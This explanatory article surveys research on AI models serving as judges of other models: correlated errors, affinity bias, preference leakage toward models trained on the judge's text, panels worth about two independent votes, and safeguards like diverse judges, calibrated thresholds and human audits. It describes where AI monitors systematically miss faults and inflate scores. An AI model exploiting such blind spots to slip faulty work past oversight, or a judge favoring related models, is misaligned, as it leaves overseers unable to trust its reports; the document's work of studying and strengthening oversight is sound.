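GPT-5.5 missed nearly all the fake crisis videos, but this is very little evidence about whether it would miss a bug in a program. To find that out, researchers have to give it programs with bugs.

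### What does carry over

Some weaknesses of AI judges, such as misplaced thresholds, have little to do with media. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 open models whether claims were true. The models leaned towards "yes". On average, a pair of models both accepted 30.2% of the false claims. The researchers then adjusted each model's cutoff so that it accepted claims only as often as a probe trained on the model's activations did. The figure fell to 13.3%, so more than half of the shared misses came from the lean towards "yes". However, a stricter cutoff will also make a model reject more true claims.

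The form of the request also affects models that judge quality, which favor their own output less when given a rubric. The reasons they give need the same caution as the remarks about smooth skin in portraits. A model that approves a program because it "handles all edge cases" may be producing a stock phrase, so the claim needs to be checked by running an edge case.

A judge that works well on familiar material may also do badly on a new model or subject, as image detectors do on new generators. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims from those that two models had both accepted. Its AUC was 82% on new claims from the datasets it had trained on, but 64% to 66% on other datasets.

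Weaknesses that come from working with images or video don't apply when an AI checks another AI's code or written answers. A model reviewing a short program receives all of the evidence, unlike one that judges a video from 16 shrunken stills and never receives most of it. Compression, which erases traces in pixels, doesn't change the wording of an answer.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

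The four models that judged photographs of damaged goods tended to fail on the same images. Shared errors like these are a bigger problem when one AI oversees another, because the judge may have the same weaknesses as the model it is checking.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are faulty. A judge that independently misses 10% of faults lets 10 through, or 1% of all answers. If weaknesses it shares with the model make it miss 60% of the faults, it lets 60 through, or 6%. The judge's overall accuracy could be the same in both cases if it wrongly rejected fewer good answers in the second.

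Gorbett and colleagues use a standard formula for the overlap:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the rest comes from correlation. With both error rates at 10%, the overlap is 1% plus 9% times the correlation, so the 6% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

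The table applies the formula to a model that is wrong 10% of the time. The correlations of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured with one kind of probe.

| Judge's error rate | Correlation with the model's errors | Faults that slip through per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 33 |
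| 10% | 0.36 | 42 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 29 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 60 |

In this example, halving the judge's error rate helps more than replacing it with an equally accurate judge from another family.

### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a larger leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

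Random choice is a low baseline for how often models should agree on a wrong answer, because wrong options are rarely equally plausible. If one wrong option is especially plausible, independent models will choose it too, so part of the agreement above the baseline comes from the questions.

This 60% covers only questions that both models get wrong, unlike the 60% in the earlier example. Suppose a judge would be wrong on half of the questions that another model got wrong, and would choose the same wrong answer on 60% of that half. It would accept 30% of the other model's wrong answers. If one in ten of that model's answers were wrong, 3% of all its answers would be wrong but accepted by the judge.

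Kim and colleagues also had leading models grade other models' answers. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given too. It underrated stronger models because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for the same effect with a finer measure of similarity. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

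CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that both models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they give to all the options. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair would agree. For example, if two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, by chance they would both be right on 64% and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, for a chance agreement of 65.3%. If they agree on 75%, CAPA is (75 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.28. Independent models score 0, and the maximum is 1.

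Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

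Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias. Like most apparent self-preference, it may result from mistakes rather than a preference for a familiar style. Here, the mistakes would be ones that the judge shares with the model it grades.

More worryingly, across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, AI judges will become less independent just as people become unable to check the work themselves. The evidence is a correlation on multiple-choice tests, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

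Later work supports the idea that AI judges are more lenient toward models similar to themselves. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues in which judges approved too many answers from the generators whose behavior was most closely tied to their own.

### Nine judges, about two votes

If single judges share errors, a panel of them is worth less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts the overlap in their errors into a number of independent votes:

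effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / 4.13). The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes made little difference.

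The "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. On the pairs that every model got wrong, about half of the errors were calling a pair a contradiction when most people did not. But the problem isn't limited to ambiguous sentences, because the panel was again worth only about two votes when choosing the better of two chatbot answers. A user also can't know which judge is best without a labeled test.

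### When a judge grades its own students

Companies often train new models on text that another model wrote. If that other model, or one related to it, later serves as the judge, it may favor the new model for the style and format it learned from that text. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines its title term as the inflated scores that result. The judge and the model that wrote the training text may be the same model, one may derive from the other, or they may belong to the same family.

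To measure it, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two small models, the students, on each set of answers. All three large models then judged the students against one another.

The preference leakage score for a pair of judges compares the win rates they give to the same student. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o is the judge, but 40% when Gemini is the judge. The average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. Gemini's student also wins 60% when Gemini is the judge, which is also 20% above its average. The score is the average of these two excesses, or 20%.

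| Student model | Teachers that also judged | Score on Arena-Hard | Score on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% |

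Every large score involves Gemini. The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither judge favored its own student, or that the two judges share the same preferences, which comparing them wouldn't detect. The score also includes no independent measure of quality, so it doesn't show which judge was wrong.

Still, the bias grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, as one would expect if the students were picking up their teacher's habits. It was also stronger on subjective questions.

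A rule that no model may grade itself doesn't prevent preference leakage, in which a judge favors a "student" model trained on its text. The student has a different name and may come from a different company, so the rule doesn't cover it. These relationships are also hard to detect, because Li and colleagues found that judges had difficulty recognizing their own students' work, and companies seldom disclose whose text their models trained on.

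### What AI judges do well

AI judges are most reliable when an answer is easier to check than to produce. A timetable for 40 exams may take hours to write, but finding a student with two exams at the same time is quick. In the best cases, a program does the checking, and the AI judge's opinion hardly matters. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that oversight has shown promise on such tasks, but warn that a judge's stylistic preferences may still influence its scores.

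An AI judge can also help people without making the final decision. In the receipt study, a note that the prices didn't add up would have given the human raters something they could check in seconds.

A detector that makes mistakes can still save reviewers a good deal of time. Gorbett and colleagues used their detector to rank accepted claims by how suspicious they were. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the most suspicious tenth were false, compared with the 5% to 18% expected in a random selection. The detector needs access to the models' activations, so an outsider couldn't use it on a closed chatbot.

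The other large advantage of AI judges is that they cost less than human checkers, so they can check far more answers. Suppose a model produces a million answers a week, 100,000 of them faulty. People who check 1,000 answers at random will find about 100 faults. An AI judge that checks every answer and misses 60% of the faults will still find 40,000. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers, that adds 45,000 false alarms, so 47% of the answers it flags are faulty. People who check 1,000 of the flagged answers will therefore find about 470 faults.

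A judge can improve a model that is potentially stronger than itself. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller, specialized ones. The smaller models had an average accuracy of 79.2%, while the larger ones rose from 75.1% before training to 82.5% after. The larger models gained most when their mistakes differed from those of the smaller model that supplied the labels.

### Judging research proposals

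No program can check whether a research plan is worth carrying out. If AI systems are to do safety research themselves, other AI systems will probably have to help choose between plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers felt confident about and whose scores differed by at least two points. Because the same model wrote both proposals in each pair, self-preference can't favor either one.

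Claude Fable 5, the best model in August 2026, chose the researchers' favorite 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would choose it 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both leading models on general tests, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Fable's true rate could be from 50% to 70%, and a model that guesses will score below 50% about half the time. The test therefore can't rank the models, but it gives reason to think they were worse than the researchers.

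The labels are also opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Fable scored 69% on 74 pairs of proposals written for different research questions, which was better than its overall score. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how directly each one answered it. Better instructions might correct this.

A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable had written few words of reasoning and couldn't search the web. Both people and Fable might do better with more time and tools.

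*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions and labeled with reviewers' soundness scores. At that size, the margin of error for a yes-or-no verdict would be about 3 percentage points.

Models do much better when they can see results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on a fixed problem, while a separate AI system wrote the code and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The study used only eight tasks, and the uncertainty range for the model's advantage is 1.15 to 4.37 times. The contrast with *TASTE* is still instructive, because models can correct their judgment when an experiment fails, which they can't do with a proposal on paper.

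### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Choosing a judge from another model family, the most common advice, does little on average. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another kind of probe, the difference was slightly reversed. However, the models in this study all judged the same fixed claims, and a judge might share more errors with a model from its own family when grading that model's answers.

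Using a checker from a different model family may matter much more when a model has a specific fault that a checker from the same family could inherit. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, which are models trained to interpret another model's activations. The researchers gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it had inherited but caught the other. Researchers have looked for this kind of blind spot in models judging images from their own company's generators, and mostly have not found it.

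Company names are also a crude guide to how different two models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure the difference directly. They compress two models' replies to the same prompt, first separately and then joined. If the joined text compresses to little more than the size of one compressed reply, the replies share a lot of structure. The researchers then remove the part of the result that length and character frequencies would predict.

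Among 38 models, pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the correlation was modest, averaging −0.22. Panels of five models chosen for their diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels. Differences in the meaning of the models' replies didn't predict fewer shared wrong answers once this measure was held constant.

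Hiding who wrote an answer is easy and removes the effect of a label such as "your own selection", but it can't remove preference leakage or any other bias that comes from the text itself.

Thresholds set on labeled samples have better support, because so many judges lean strongly towards one answer. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's errors separately for every model it grades. Labeling takes the most work. To estimate a miss rate of about 10% to within 3 points, people need roughly 380 faulty answers, and if one answer in ten is faulty, they have to check about 3,800 to find them. Kohli reports that Dorner and colleagues (2025) proved that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction for bias can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

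A judge may also do better if it can pass hard cases to a person. In Kohli's results, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of those. On the remaining 681, the majority was right only about 63% of the time. A panel that answered only when unanimous would be much more accurate, but it would leave about two thirds of the pairs to people.

However, disagreement between judges reveals only some of their mistakes. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, a second model's disagreement exposed only about 40% of the mistakes made by the more accurate of two probes, because both probes made the rest.

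Gorbett and colleagues point out that some shared mistakes can be detected without labels. A model that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72 must be wrong once. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim too. Those 6 contradictions prove that the models share errors on at least 6% of the pairs. A consistency check misses the shared errors in the other 4, because at least one model rejects the true claim and so doesn't contradict itself. The check can therefore prove that a panel of models is unreliable, but not that it is reliable.

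Human audits can find faults that every AI judge misses if the auditors also check answers the judges approved. Checking only flagged answers would measure false alarms but not missed faults. If people check 300 randomly chosen approved answers and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the approved answers contain a fault they would recognize.

People make mistakes too, but theirs seem to overlap less. By Kohli's measure, human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the datasets where the nine models provided 2.2 to 2.5. Letting auditors discuss hard questions also helps. In the *TASTE* project, estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before they discussed the proposals. Among judgments they felt strongly about afterward, it was 68%, partly because discussion exposed cases where someone had misread a proposal.
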